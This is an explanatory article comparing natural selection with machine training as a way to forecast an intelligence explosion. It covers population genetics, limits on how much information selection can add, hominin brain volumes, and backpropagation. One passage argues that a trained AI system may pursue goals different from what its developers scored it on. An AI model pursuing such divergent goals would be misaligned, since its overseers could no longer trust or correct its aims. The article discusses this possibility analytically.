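# Human evolution as an analogy for an intelligence explosion

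## The question, and the two processes it compares

Human evolution is the only known case in which a general intelligence came into existence, so people who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat it as a precedent. They want to forecast an intelligence explosion, which is self-reinforcing growth in machine intelligence that occurs because smarter machines are better at designing smarter machines. Some forecasters read the human past as evidence that such an explosion could happen, perhaps quickly. Others reply that natural selection and the training of computer models are too different for people to learn much about one from the other.

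The history contains a puzzle that comes in two forms, one of which is about selection. All living things descend from a common ancestor, which *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* uses genetic dating to place about 4.2 billion years ago. Since then, selection has produced eyes, wings and immune systems, but nothing more intelligent than a human being. Why has it gone that far and no further? It may not have stopped, since selection works slowly and *Homo sapiens* has existed for somewhat over 300,000 years, less than a hundredth of one percent of that time.

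The other form is about humans. People did not use their ability to reason, plan and make tools to improve their own brains, and then use the better brains to make still better ones, though one might have expected them to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, makes this point in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences that he first posted in 2008. People today have the same prefrontal cortex, temporal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers. Writing and science gave them better methods of thinking, but discovering Bayes's theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence) did not give its discoverer a brain that follows it.

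### Optimisation, selection and gradient descent

Both forms of the puzzle treat selection and human thought as examples of what is usually called an optimisation process, which is any process that repeatedly finds rare, high-scoring outcomes in a large space of possibilities, with or without foresight. Yudkowsky explains the idea with a car. If its parts were rearranged at random, the result would almost never be a vehicle, or even a cart that rolls, yet car makers find arrangements that can carry a passenger every working day. A car is therefore improbable only by comparison with a random arrangement of its parts.

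The score depends on the process. For a car, it is roughly how well the car serves people who want to travel. For natural selection, it is fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring, or gene copies, that a variant leaves relative to others in the population. Nobody sets or aims at this score. Yudkowsky concedes that the label is approximate in both cases, since neither evolution nor a human has one consistent set of preferences.

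In the 1970s, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reviews. Individuals must differ from one another, offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. Darwin's example was a population of wolves in which a few have unusually long legs. Those wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs, which tend to have long legs too. Over enough generations, long legs spread through the population.

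The simplest mathematical model follows the share of one gene variant from one generation to the next. Suppose a variant for long legs makes up a share *p* of all the copies of some gene, and the alternative makes up the rest, *q* = 1 − *p*. Wolves with two copies of the variant have fitness *a*, wolves with one copy have fitness *b*, and wolves with none have fitness *c*. The variant's share in the next generation is then

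*p*′ = (*a p*² + *b p q*) / (*a p*² + 2*b p q* + *c q*²)

Suppose the variant starts at 10 percent and each copy adds 5 percentage points to fitness, so that *a* = 1.10, *b* = 1.05 and *c* = 1. After one generation its share is about 10.4 percent, and the next generation starts from there. But selection has no built-in direction, and the same equation can also lead to a stable mix. If wolves with one copy do best (*b* is the largest of the three), the shares settle at a balance and neither variant takes over, although selection continues in every generation.

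AI developers use a different procedure, called gradient descent. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means finding parameter values that make its output useful. As *Language Models* (2023) explains for lay readers, the developer first picks a loss function, which gives a lower number when the network performs better. The computer then uses calculus to find the small change to all the parameters that lowers the loss most steeply, makes that change, and repeats the process.

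A network with a single parameter shows the arithmetic. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *w*, the input is 2, the right answer is 10, and *w* starts at 3. The output is 6. If the loss is the squared error, as in a worked example in *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025), it is (10 − 6)² = 16. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as *w* rises, is −16, so *w* should increase. The size of the increase depends on the learning rate, a step size that the developer usually fixes before training. At a learning rate of 0.05, *w* moves from 3 to 3.8, the output rises to 7.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Training a large language model repeats this process with billions of parameters and a loss that measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of a text.

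Unlike gradient descent on the one-parameter network, selection produced brains, which do their own learning. There are therefore two processes, one inside the other. The outer loop is the slow process that shapes a learner, and the inner loop is the faster learning that the learner does.

```
Outer loop, over many generations:
genomes → brains → behaviour → surviving offspring → new genomes

Inner loop, within one life:
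experience → changes in the brain → new behaviour → new experience
```

People who disagree about the analogy often disagree first about where AI training fits in it. Some see gradient descent as the outer loop and whatever the trained model works out during a task as the inner loop. Others compare training to a single long childhood, with the researchers who choose the network's design in the role of evolution.

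### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than any of these models, and it didn't start from biology. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers sometimes omit this proviso. For example, the quotation of this passage in Yudkowsky (2013),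 *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, ends just before it.

Good also answered an objection that still comes up. The British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. This is a substantial assumption, and he did not derive the factor of two. It implies that human intelligence is not a special point on the scale, and that going from there to ultraintelligence would cost about as much as reaching human level in the first place.

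Good also doesn't say how much better each machine would be than its designer. If the gains shrink quickly from one round to the next, the explosion would die out. Yudkowsky uses the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much further improvement a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. The human record is relevant because it is the longest one available of what intelligence can do. But it is awkward to use, because humans never ran the loop that Good described. They invented farming, science and computers, but could never use these gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons.

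### From the chimpanzee split to modern science

The human and chimpanzee lineages split between about 5.5 and 9 million years ago, and recent work has not settled the date. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) puts the split at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. *Parting ways* (d'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues, 2026) pools genome-based estimates published since 2005 and puts it at 8.0 million, with a 95 percent interval of 7.3 to 8.7 million. The date is uncertain partly because geneticists convert differences in DNA into years by assuming a rate of change, and that rate falls when generations get longer, as they did in apes and especially in humans. Fossils lend some support to the older date. *Sahelanthropus*, an ape-like creature from Chad, lived a little over seven million years ago. If it belongs to the human lineage, as many specialists think, or even to the chimpanzee one,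 the split had already happened by then and the 2025 estimate is too recent.

The evidence for brain size is the space inside fossil skulls. The volumes below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023), in which the anthropologist Ian Tattersall compiled averages for each species.

| When | Species or event | Average brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5–9 million years ago | Split from chimpanzees | 405 ml (living chimpanzees) |
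| 3.9–3.0 million years ago | *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 ml |
| From just under 2 million years ago | *Homo erectus* in the broad sense | 825 ml (early African skulls), 959 ml (Java and China) |
| About 600,000–200,000 years ago | *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 ml |
| Over 300,000 years ago | Earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils | 1,375 and 1,467 ml (two skulls from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco) |
| About 50,000–12,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* of the Upper Palaeolithic | 1,499 ml |
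| About 12,000 years ago | Farming begins | |
| About 400 years ago | Modern experimental science begins | |
| Today | *Homo sapiens* | 1,330 ml |

The row for the earliest *Homo sapiens* is less certain than it looks, since the species probably had no sharp beginning. Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026), in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, count the Jebel Irhoud people as *Homo sapiens*, while Tattersall does not. Hublin's team also describes jaws, teeth and vertebrae from a cave in Casablanca, about 773,000 years old, that appear to come from a population near the root of the human line.

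Brain volume has roughly tripled since *Australopithecus*, and nearly all of that growth happened in the last two million years, about a twentieth of one percent of the history of life. It is less clear whether the growth came in jumps. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, finds two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, with a long standstill between them. Tattersall thinks most increases coincided with the arrival of new species. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body mass and shared ancestry, and concluded instead that brains grew gradually within each species and grew faster in the later ones. Their statistical treatment is more careful, since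 a comparison of species averages cannot separate growth within a species from a jump between two. But it still depends on sorting the skulls into the right species, and Tattersall complains that his colleagues recognise too few.

Brain volume is also a poor measure of what people can do. The average human brain is now about 11 percent smaller than in the Upper Palaeolithic, and farming, writing and science all came after brain size peaked. Most of what separates a physicist from a hunter of 30,000 years ago is culture, which people pass on by teaching rather than through their genes.

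### What people infer from this history

People draw three inferences from these events. They are separate claims, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

The most modest claim is that superhuman intelligence is reachable. Here that means a superhuman optimiser, a single mind or system that reaches goals across most domains far better than any human or human organisation. The argument is that if a process with no foresight could produce human minds, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to match that result and then surpass it. Matching it requires that developers can run a search as effective as the one selection carried out. Surpassing it also requires that whatever kept brains from growing further was a constraint of having a body, such as the need for food or the difficulty of childbirth, and not a limit on intelligence itself.

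A bolder inference concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives with similar brains, yet only humans have built cities, so perhaps a small improvement in a machine could also bring a sudden leap in what it can do. This inference depends on more facts than the claim about reachability does. Selection must have favoured intelligence fairly steadily for a long time before humans appeared, because if it began to do so only recently, the late spurt reflects a change in what selection favoured. The human advantage must come largely from better brains and not just from accumulated culture. Further gains in intelligence must not have become steeply harder. Anyone who expects the leap to continue, with each improvement helping to produce the next, also needs evidence about self-improvement, which human evolution can't provide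 directly.

The last inference is that a trained mind may not share its trainer's goal. Natural selection favored human ancestors who left more copies of their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. By analogy, a developer might score a model on one thing and end up with a system that pursues another. This inference depends on how far human aims depart from fitness, and why, rather than on brain volumes or dates. It also depends on whether gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter of the model directly, leaves as much room for such a gap as selection did, since selection could act on brains only through genes.

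## How fast natural selection can change a species

At 25 years per generation, *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 12,000 generations. The human line has been separate from the chimpanzee line for roughly 250,000 generations, if the split came a little over six million years ago. How much natural selection could change in that time depends on how long a useful mutation takes to spread and how many can spread at once. Population geneticists can calculate the spread of one mutation fairly exactly, but they have argued since the 1950s about how many can spread together.

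### One mutation, from a single copy to fixation

A new mutation starts as one copy in one individual. Suppose it gives an advantage *s*, meaning that carriers leave on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as everyone else. Most such mutations still disappear, because the first carrier may die young or pass on only the other version of the gene. With an advantage of 3 percent, each copy leaves 1.03 copies on average. If the actual number varies at random around that average, there is a 36 percent chance that the next generation has no copy.

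The probability of fixation, the point at which every member of the population has the variant, follows from the same reasoning. Let π be the probability that the descendants of one copy never die out. For the mutation to vanish, every copy in the next generation must fail to found a lasting line. If the number of copies follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for random counts, this gives

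1 − π = e^(−(1 + *s*)π)

When *s* is small, the solution is close to π = 2*s*, a result that the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1927. It doesn't depend on population size, because nearly all the risk of losing the mutation comes in the early generations, when the mutation is rare in any population.

Once a variant gets through this stage, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers rises by a factor of 1 + *s* in each generation. In a population of *N*, the ratio has to rise from about 1 : *N* to about *N* : 1, a factor of *N*², which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

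Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, applies both formulas to a mutation with a 3 percent advantage, which he considers large. It has a 6 percent chance of fixation, which would take about 875 generations, or 22,000 years, in a population of 500,000. If such a mutation had appeared when farming began, about a quarter of the population would still lack it. The time to fixation depends much more on the size of the advantage than on the size of the population. In a population of 100,000, the same mutation would still take 768 generations, while one with a 1 percent advantage in a population of a million would take 2,763 generations, or close to 70,000 years.

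The mutation also has to occur. Each DNA letter is miscopied about once in 100 million copies, so Yudkowsky estimates that a particular change appears about once every 100 generations in a population of a million. Each occurrence has a 6 percent chance of spreading through the population, so the average wait for one that does is about 1,700 generations, longer than the spread itself takes. Evolution is often faster than this because many different mutations may have the same effect and some useful variants are already present when conditions change. Fruit flies, for example, can adapt measurably within a season.

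### Side by side, or one after another

Mutations that help independently of each other can spread through a species at the same time, and sex makes this much easier. In a species that reproduces by cloning, good mutations in two individuals compete, because no descendant can have both unless one of the mutations happens again in the other line. Sex mixes the parents' genomes, so a child can inherit both mutations.

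Mutations that depend on each other spread more slowly. In Yudkowsky's example, variant B gives a 5 percent advantage to individuals who also have variant A, and none to anyone else. While only 1 percent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky concludes that each part of a complex adaptation needs about a thousand generations of its own, and that the whole adaptation may take several million years.

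This is a little pessimistic, because B can start to spread before everyone has A. When half the population has A, B's average advantage is already 2.5 percent. On the figures above, with a population of a million and an advantage of 3 percent, each step takes about 1,700 generations of waiting and 460 of spreading. Ten steps in a row would take about half a million years, well within the time since the split from chimpanzees. With smaller advantages or a smaller population, they would take longer, perhaps much longer.

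Selection also can't prepare for a later step. A variant spreads if it helps now, and its usefulness after some future change has no effect on its chances. Gradient descent lacks this foresight too. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the freely rotating wheel, which he counts as having evolved only three times. Two of his cases are ATP synthase, an enzyme that turns as it makes the cell's fuel, and the flagellum, the spinning tail with which many bacteria swim. Both are molecular machines, and no animal rolls on wheels. A wheel needs an axle, a bearing and something to turn it, and half of these parts may be useless without the rest. An engineer can make the axle first because she already plans to make the wheel. But animals may lack wheels partly because wheels would be of little use to them, which weakens the example. Wheels work badly on rough ground, and a living wheel would need a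 blood supply across a rotating joint.

### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 Haldane tried to work out how many substitutions a species can afford, where a substitution is the replacement of one gene variant by another throughout the population. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025), in *Substitution load revisited*, reconstruct his argument. He counted "selective deaths", the deaths (or missing births) that happen only because an individual lacks the better variant. If a share *p* of a population of *N* already has the variant, there are *s*(1 − *p*)*N* of them in a generation. In the simplest case, with one copy of each gene per individual, the sum over the whole substitution is

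selective deaths ≈ *N* × ln(1/*p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the variant's starting share. The advantage *s* has dropped out, because weaker selection causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations. If the variant starts at one in 10,000, the total is 9.2 times the population, or 18.4 times in a typical case with two copies of each gene. Haldane used 30 to be cautious. He then assumed that selection could account for no more than about 10 percent of deaths over the long run. At that rate, a species completes one substitution every 300 generations.

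Later geneticists disputed several steps of Haldane's argument. Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one that carries every good variant now spreading, but when many are spreading, no such individual exists. In 1970 Warren Ewens used the best individual likely to be alive instead, which reduced the calculated gap between substitutions to about 20 generations for variants with a 1 percent advantage. John Maynard Smith had pointed out in 1968 that one death can count towards many substitutions if the individuals who die are those with the fewest good variants. His model also assumed that the survivors can always produce enough young to refill the population, so it is hard to tell which assumption was responsible for its result.

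In 1971, Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein each derived a version that uses surplus offspring instead of the ideal individual. If each adult has *k* offspring for selection to choose among, the gap between substitutions is at least ln(1/*p*₀)/ln(*k*) generations. Haldane's 10 percent corresponds to *k* = 1.1, which gives 97 generations, while *k* = 2 gives 13.

The result therefore depends heavily on the 10 percent, which Haldane took from the little evidence he had. Matheson and colleagues estimated that selective deaths made up between 8.5 and 95 percent of all deaths in an experiment with 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown in pots under eight combinations of place, watering and crowding. Thale cress is a poor guide to apes, however, because a plant can scatter hundreds of seeds, while a woman rarely has more than 20 children, so selection has fewer offspring to act on.

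Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* raises a further objection, about the kind of competition. Under hard selection, each individual survives or dies on its own quality, whatever its rivals are like. But if a forest has room for a fixed number of trees, most seedlings will die in any case, and selection only affects which ones. Better variants then spread without causing extra deaths.

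### Measuring the gain in bits

Motoo Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, converted Haldane's cost into bits of information. One bit is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities. If a variant makes up one in 10,000 copies of a gene, a copy drawn at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being that variant. After fixation it is certain to be, so selection has added log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. Haldane's 9.2 is the natural logarithm of 10,000, so the two men had measured the same thing in different units, as de Vladar and Barton (2011) explain in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*. Kimura put the loss of fitness from ongoing substitutions at 0.199, or 0.29 bits per generation, and used this to estimate that animals had gained about 100 million bits since the start of the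 Cambrian period, 500 million years before. De Vladar and Barton add that the equivalence between cost and information holds for species without sex but fails once parents' genes recombine.

Robert Worden, a British researcher, derived a similar limit in 1995 and claimed that it does hold for species that reproduce sexually. He restates it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He measures information in bodies and behaviour, not in DNA. For example, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. If a couple has *c* offspring on average and two survive to replace them, selection can add at most about log₂(*c*/2) bits per generation. That is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen, and it is the total for all traits, including the brain and the immune system. Worden concedes that his proof isn't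 rigorous.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. If *G* is 10,000 and the positions are set at random, individuals have about 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50, and removing the less fit half raises the average by about 40. Mating reshuffles the survivors' genomes and restores the variation, so the next round adds a similar number. The gain per generation is proportional to the square root of *G*. Without mating, the variation runs out and the gain falls to about 1 bit per generation.

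For a genome with 100 million bits, MacKay's result would mean up to 10,000 bits per generation. It assumes that the effects of genes add up, which Worden calls absurd. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. This objection has force where one missing part makes the whole fail, but it is weaker for many small advantages. MacKay's model uses only the ranking of individuals, and multiplying such advantages produces the same ranking as adding their logarithms. He also claimed only that small changes to an existing genome add up approximately.

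Worden's example is a new sense organ that takes 40 bits and raises fitness by 20 percent. He divides it into ten stages of 4 bits, each of which needs 130 generations to reach half the population. The ten stages take 1,300 generations in total, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden assumes that the stages come one after another, while MacKay assumes that all positions improve together, so their results describe different kinds of evolution. Real species do some of both.

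Yudkowsky introduced the one-bit limit to readers interested in AI with *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). He also used the limit to calculate that selection could protect at most 25 megabytes of a mammal's DNA from copying errors, but withdrew the calculation after his own simulation of a sexual population failed to match it. In Wei Dai's version of the simulation, the amount of protected DNA appeared to grow with the inverse square of the mutation rate. This agrees with the theory that de Vladar and Barton report, in which selection can maintain at most 1/μ genes without sex and as many as 1/μ² with free recombination, where μ is the mutation rate per gene.

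Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, go a long way towards settling the dispute. They define information as the difference that selection makes to the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes, compared with chance alone. A position with two equally likely versions gains one bit if selection makes one version certain. If selection only raises that version to two-thirds, the gain is about 0.08 bits. They then prove that the gain per generation is at most

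*k* × *N* × *C*

Here *N* is the population size, *C* measures how much fitness varies among individuals, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones. Because this limit depends on *N*, it can be thousands of times higher than Kimura's or Worden's. A population gets near it only when selection on each gene is weak. Strong selection is less efficient because much of it goes into making a variant spread quickly rather than making it more likely to eventually take over the population. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their models, and their strict limits correspond to the case in which selection is as strong as possible.

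In a simulation with 1,000 positions, Hledík and colleagues gave the beneficial version at each position an advantage of 1 percent. Selection shifted each position by only about 0.09 bits, but together the positions held 88 bits of information about the animal's overall trait. Studies of human genomes suggest that many real traits also depend on large numbers of genes with small effects.

### How much selection could have added since the split from chimpanzees

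The table applies each limit to 250,000 generations. The figures for Ewens, Nei and Felsenstein use the assumptions described above. For Hledík and colleagues, the table uses their example of *C* = 0.03 and an effective population of 10,000. The effective population size determines how large a role chance plays, and it is usually far below the head count.

| Source of the limit | Fastest rate | Over 250,000 generations |
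|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 1 substitution per 300 generations | about 830 substitutions |
| Nei and Felsenstein | 1 per 97 generations | about 2,600 substitutions |
| Ewens | 1 per 20 generations | about 12,500 substitutions |
| Kimura | 0.29 bits per generation | 9 kilobytes |
| Worden | 1 bit per generation | 31 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues | 600 bits per generation | 19 megabytes |
| MacKay | 10,000 bits per generation | more than the model genome can hold |

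The genomes differ far more than the low figures allow, and creationists have used the mismatch to argue against evolution. TalkOrigins' *Claim CB121* answers a 1993 version of this argument by Walter ReMine, who compared a limit of 1,667 substitutions in ten million years with 48 million differences between humans and apes. The 48 million must be differences in DNA letters, although ReMine's claim is worded as differences in genes, because humans have only about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Genome sequencing has since revised the count without changing its order of magnitude.

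Selection isn't needed to explain most of these differences. Each person has about 70 new mutations, according to *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology*, or 35 in each of the two copies of the genome. Mutations that don't affect fitness spread or vanish by chance. In a population with 2*N* copies of the genome, 35 × 2*N* new mutations arise per generation and each has a 1 in 2*N* chance of becoming fixed, so about 35 become fixed per generation whatever the population size. Over 250,000 generations, that makes nearly nine million fixed mutations in the human lineage, whose share of the differences is about 24 million. The rest isn't evidence of selection either, because some of the DNA had diverged before the species did, and mutations accumulated faster per year when generations were shorter.

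Haldane's dilemma was one of Kimura's reasons for proposing in 1968 that most changes in DNA are neutral. That proposal is now somewhat less well supported for protein-coding DNA, where recent estimates of the share of changes driven by selection can be high, as Matheson and colleagues note. Even so, Ewens's 12,500 substitutions would be only 0.05 percent of the changes in the human lineage.

Counting the DNA letters where a change does harm doesn't show how fast natural selection can change a species. At least 7 percent of the human genome consists of such letters, which comes to 49 megabytes at two bits per letter, but most of that information is far older than humans. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show why the method is unreliable even for old information. In their model, every letter of a genome affects the usefulness of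 every other. A bacterium that starts with five million random letters gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change makes it worse. Every letter then counts as protected by selection, which suggests ten million bits, although selection has changed only about 17 letters.

The amount of genetic difference between humans and the common ancestor that is due to selection is therefore uncertain by a factor of hundreds. Hledík and colleagues doubt that evolution came near their upper limit, because some selection was strong and some was later reversed. The genomes also give a rough upper limit of 6 megabytes, from 24 million changed letters at two bits each, but most of those changes are neutral. Tens or hundreds of kilobytes seems a reasonable guess for the selected part.

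Worden draws a bolder conclusion about the brain by supposing that brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations of animals, or about 10 million bits in all. At that rate, the two million years in which human brains grew fastest would have added about 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. The absolute number depends on a limit that doesn't hold in general, but the proportion is more reliable. Those two million years are less than 1 percent of the time that brains have existed, so selection on brains would have had to speed up enormously for the human addition to be a large share of the total.

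Over the 12,000 generations of *Homo sapiens*, Haldane's rate allows 40 substitutions and Ewens's allows 600, spread across the whole body. If selection has produced nothing more intelligent in that time, a large part of the reason is lack of time, whether or not further steps were also harder to find.

### What the bits leave out

All these limits measure how far selection has narrowed down a gene pool or a set of traits, but they don't measure how much a genetic change affects the body as it grows. A few bits may be enough to specify that nerve cells in the embryo should divide for slightly longer. This produces a larger brain, with a skull and blood supply to match, because these tissues adjust to each other during growth. Worden accepts this and thinks that human brains mostly gained more circuits of existing kinds and few new kinds.

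The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related point in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Suppose much of a program arises at random or follows automatically from earlier parts, and a programmer can choose only a limited number of bits. Someone who reads the finished program may find that nearly all of it does something useful, including the parts nobody chose.

A natural objection is that bits per generation understate what selection does, because each animal's life tests thousands of traits together, in real weather and against real predators. Peck and Waxman propose a measure that partly accounts for this. It assumes an observer who knows how well each type of organism would reproduce in a place, and measures how much better the observer can predict which types live there by also taking natural selection into account. The types can be genomes, bodies or whole groups of organisms, and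 they expect that groups may hold much more information than individuals.

However, testing whole animals doesn't let selection exceed the limit on how much information it can store in genes. Hledík and colleagues prove that the information selection puts into bodies can't exceed the information it puts into genotypes, which in turn can't exceed the information in the state of the population. The objection is right that the effects of each bit depend on the body and surroundings in which it acts, and that animals can come to fit their environment by routes other than genes. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that learning can overcome the limit on how fast information passes from the environment into the genome.

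## Natural selection and machine training as ways of searching

Natural selection is slow partly because each life yields so little information. An animal may hunt, fight off infections and compete for mates for years, but selection depends only on how many of its offspring survive. Gradient descent calculates a separate value for every parameter at every step. This difference explains much of the gap in speed between the two processes. It also bears on which part of AI development should be compared with evolution, a question that people who use the analogy often skip.

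### One score for each life

A species tests many gene variants at once, because every individual carries a different combination. The number of surviving offspring is a noisy score for that combination. The number of copies a gene variant leaves typically varies by about 1 in either direction, so for a mutation with a 3 percent advantage, even the average over 1,100 carriers would have a random error as large as the advantage. The score also covers the whole animal, so if a long-legged wolf dies young of an infection, its death counts against its legs as much as against its immune system. Sex gradually separates the effects of different variants by putting each one into many different combinations over the generations.

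Natural selection accumulates gains in the gene pool, by changing how common different variants are, rather than in any individual animal. A wolf keeps the genome it was conceived with and passes a random half of it to each cub, and whatever the wolf learned is lost when it dies. A neural network in training, by contrast, is one set of parameters, and each gradient changes all of them in place, so every step builds on all the earlier ones. Developers can then copy the finished model exactly and run thousands of copies the same day, while a useful mutation needs hundreds of generations to reach every member of a species.

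Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that a system can adapt without a population or reproduction, as long as it varies, some of its states last longer than others, and each state resembles the one before. He adapts an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, a lock with 23 letter wheels that opens on the phrase "METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL". Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to open it. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, Arthur's formulas give about ten minutes when the wheels must be solved in a fixed order, and about a minute and a half when any order will do. Because there is only one lock, the time saved comes entirely from keeping partial successes.

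But this lock also shows which wheels are right. Natural selection is closer to a lock that shows only the number of correct letters, where a spin that fixed one wheel and spoiled another would look like no progress.

### What a gradient costs

A gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, whereas a count of offspring doesn't separate the effects of individual genes. The obvious way to get a gradient is to test the parameters one at a time. The developer raises one parameter slightly, runs the network, notes the change in the loss, and resets the parameter before testing the next. A network with a million parameters needs a million trial runs, plus one with nothing changed, for a single training step.

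Backpropagation, the method developers actually use, produces the same million numbers with only as much computation as a few runs. It can do this because parameters affect the loss through shared intermediate results. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then multiplies the result by *w*₂. With an input of 2, *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 1, the intermediate result is 6 and so is the output. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is 16, and it changes at a rate of 2 × (6 − 10) = −8 as the output rises. The rate for *w*₂ is −8 times the intermediate result, or −48. The rate for *w*₁ is −8 times *w*₂ times the input, or −16. The calculation runs backwards from the loss, and the −8 is computed once and used for both parameters. In a large network, huge numbers of parameters share such results.

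*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) reports that the backward method always takes less than six times as many operations as one run of the function, and typically two to three times, however many parameters there are. A million-parameter network therefore typically needs the equivalent of two or three runs per gradient instead of a million, and the advantage grows with the size of the network. The method needs more memory, because the computer has to store the intermediate results until the backward pass uses them.

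Backpropagation isn't necessarily several hundred thousand times more efficient than evolution, because selection tests many genes at once and a large population carries out millions of trials in every generation. But selection could never have used backpropagation, which requires a known and reasonably smooth formula for every step between a parameter and the loss. No such formula links a gene to the number of grandchildren, which also depends on how the embryo develops, the weather and the behaviour of rivals. However, selection can act on changes that have no gradient, such as the duplication of a whole gene. Researchers have to add layers to a network themselves because gradient descent can't.

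### Where the mathematics coincides

Under some conditions the two methods do the same thing. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a very simple form of evolution that involves a single network. At each step, the computer adds a small random number to every parameter. If the loss falls, the change stays. If the loss rises by an amount Δ*U*, the change stays with probability e^(−*β*Δ*U*), where *β* sets how strict the rule is. They proved that when the mutations are very small, the parameters *x* move on average according to

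d*x*/d*t* = −(*βσ*²/2) × gradient of the loss

where *σ* is the typical size of a mutation. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of *βσ*²/2, and individual runs scatter randomly around it. The reason is fairly simple. Random changes point equally often uphill and downhill, but the rule rejects more of the uphill ones, so the changes that remain lean in the direction of the gradient.

The team checked this on a network with 7,489 parameters that learned to reproduce a sine curve, using the strictest version of the rule, which rejects every change that raises the loss. The average of 100 evolved networks was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. With larger mutations, the two no longer matched.

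However, two methods that match on average can still need different amounts of computation. Under the strict rule, the formulas of Whitelam and colleagues give an average movement of 0.4*σ* per step along the gradient. The random part of the movement is about 61*σ* long in a network of that size, or about 150 times as long as the useful part, and this ratio rises with the square root of the number of parameters. Backpropagation has no such random part, apart from the randomness of training on a sample of the data.

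Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, offers a more general link. Frank, an evolutionary biologist, starts from the Price equation, which splits any change in a population's average into a part due to changing shares and a part due to changes in the individuals themselves. From this he derives

Δ*θ* = *M f* + *b* + *ξ*

Here Δ*θ* is the change in a set of traits or parameters, *f* is the slope of performance with respect to them, *M* rescales the movement, *b* covers other systematic influences such as momentum, and *ξ* is noise. For natural selection, *M* is the variation in the population. Suppose leg length in a wolf pack has a variance of 4 square centimetres, and each extra centimetre raises relative fitness by 1 percent. If cubs fully inherit their parents' leg length, the average rises by 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 centimetres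 per generation. If all the wolves had legs of the same length, the average wouldn't rise, even if longer legs would be useful. In plain gradient descent, *M* is the learning rate and *f* is the gradient.

Bayesian updating fits the same pattern, with hypotheses in place of organisms. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 75 percent of the time, and one toss comes up heads. Each hypothesis's new probability is its old one multiplied by the probability of heads under that hypothesis, then divided by the average probability of heads across both. This gives 0.4 for the fair coin and 0.6 for the biased one. A gene variant's share of a population changes by the same arithmetic, with fitness in place of predictive success.

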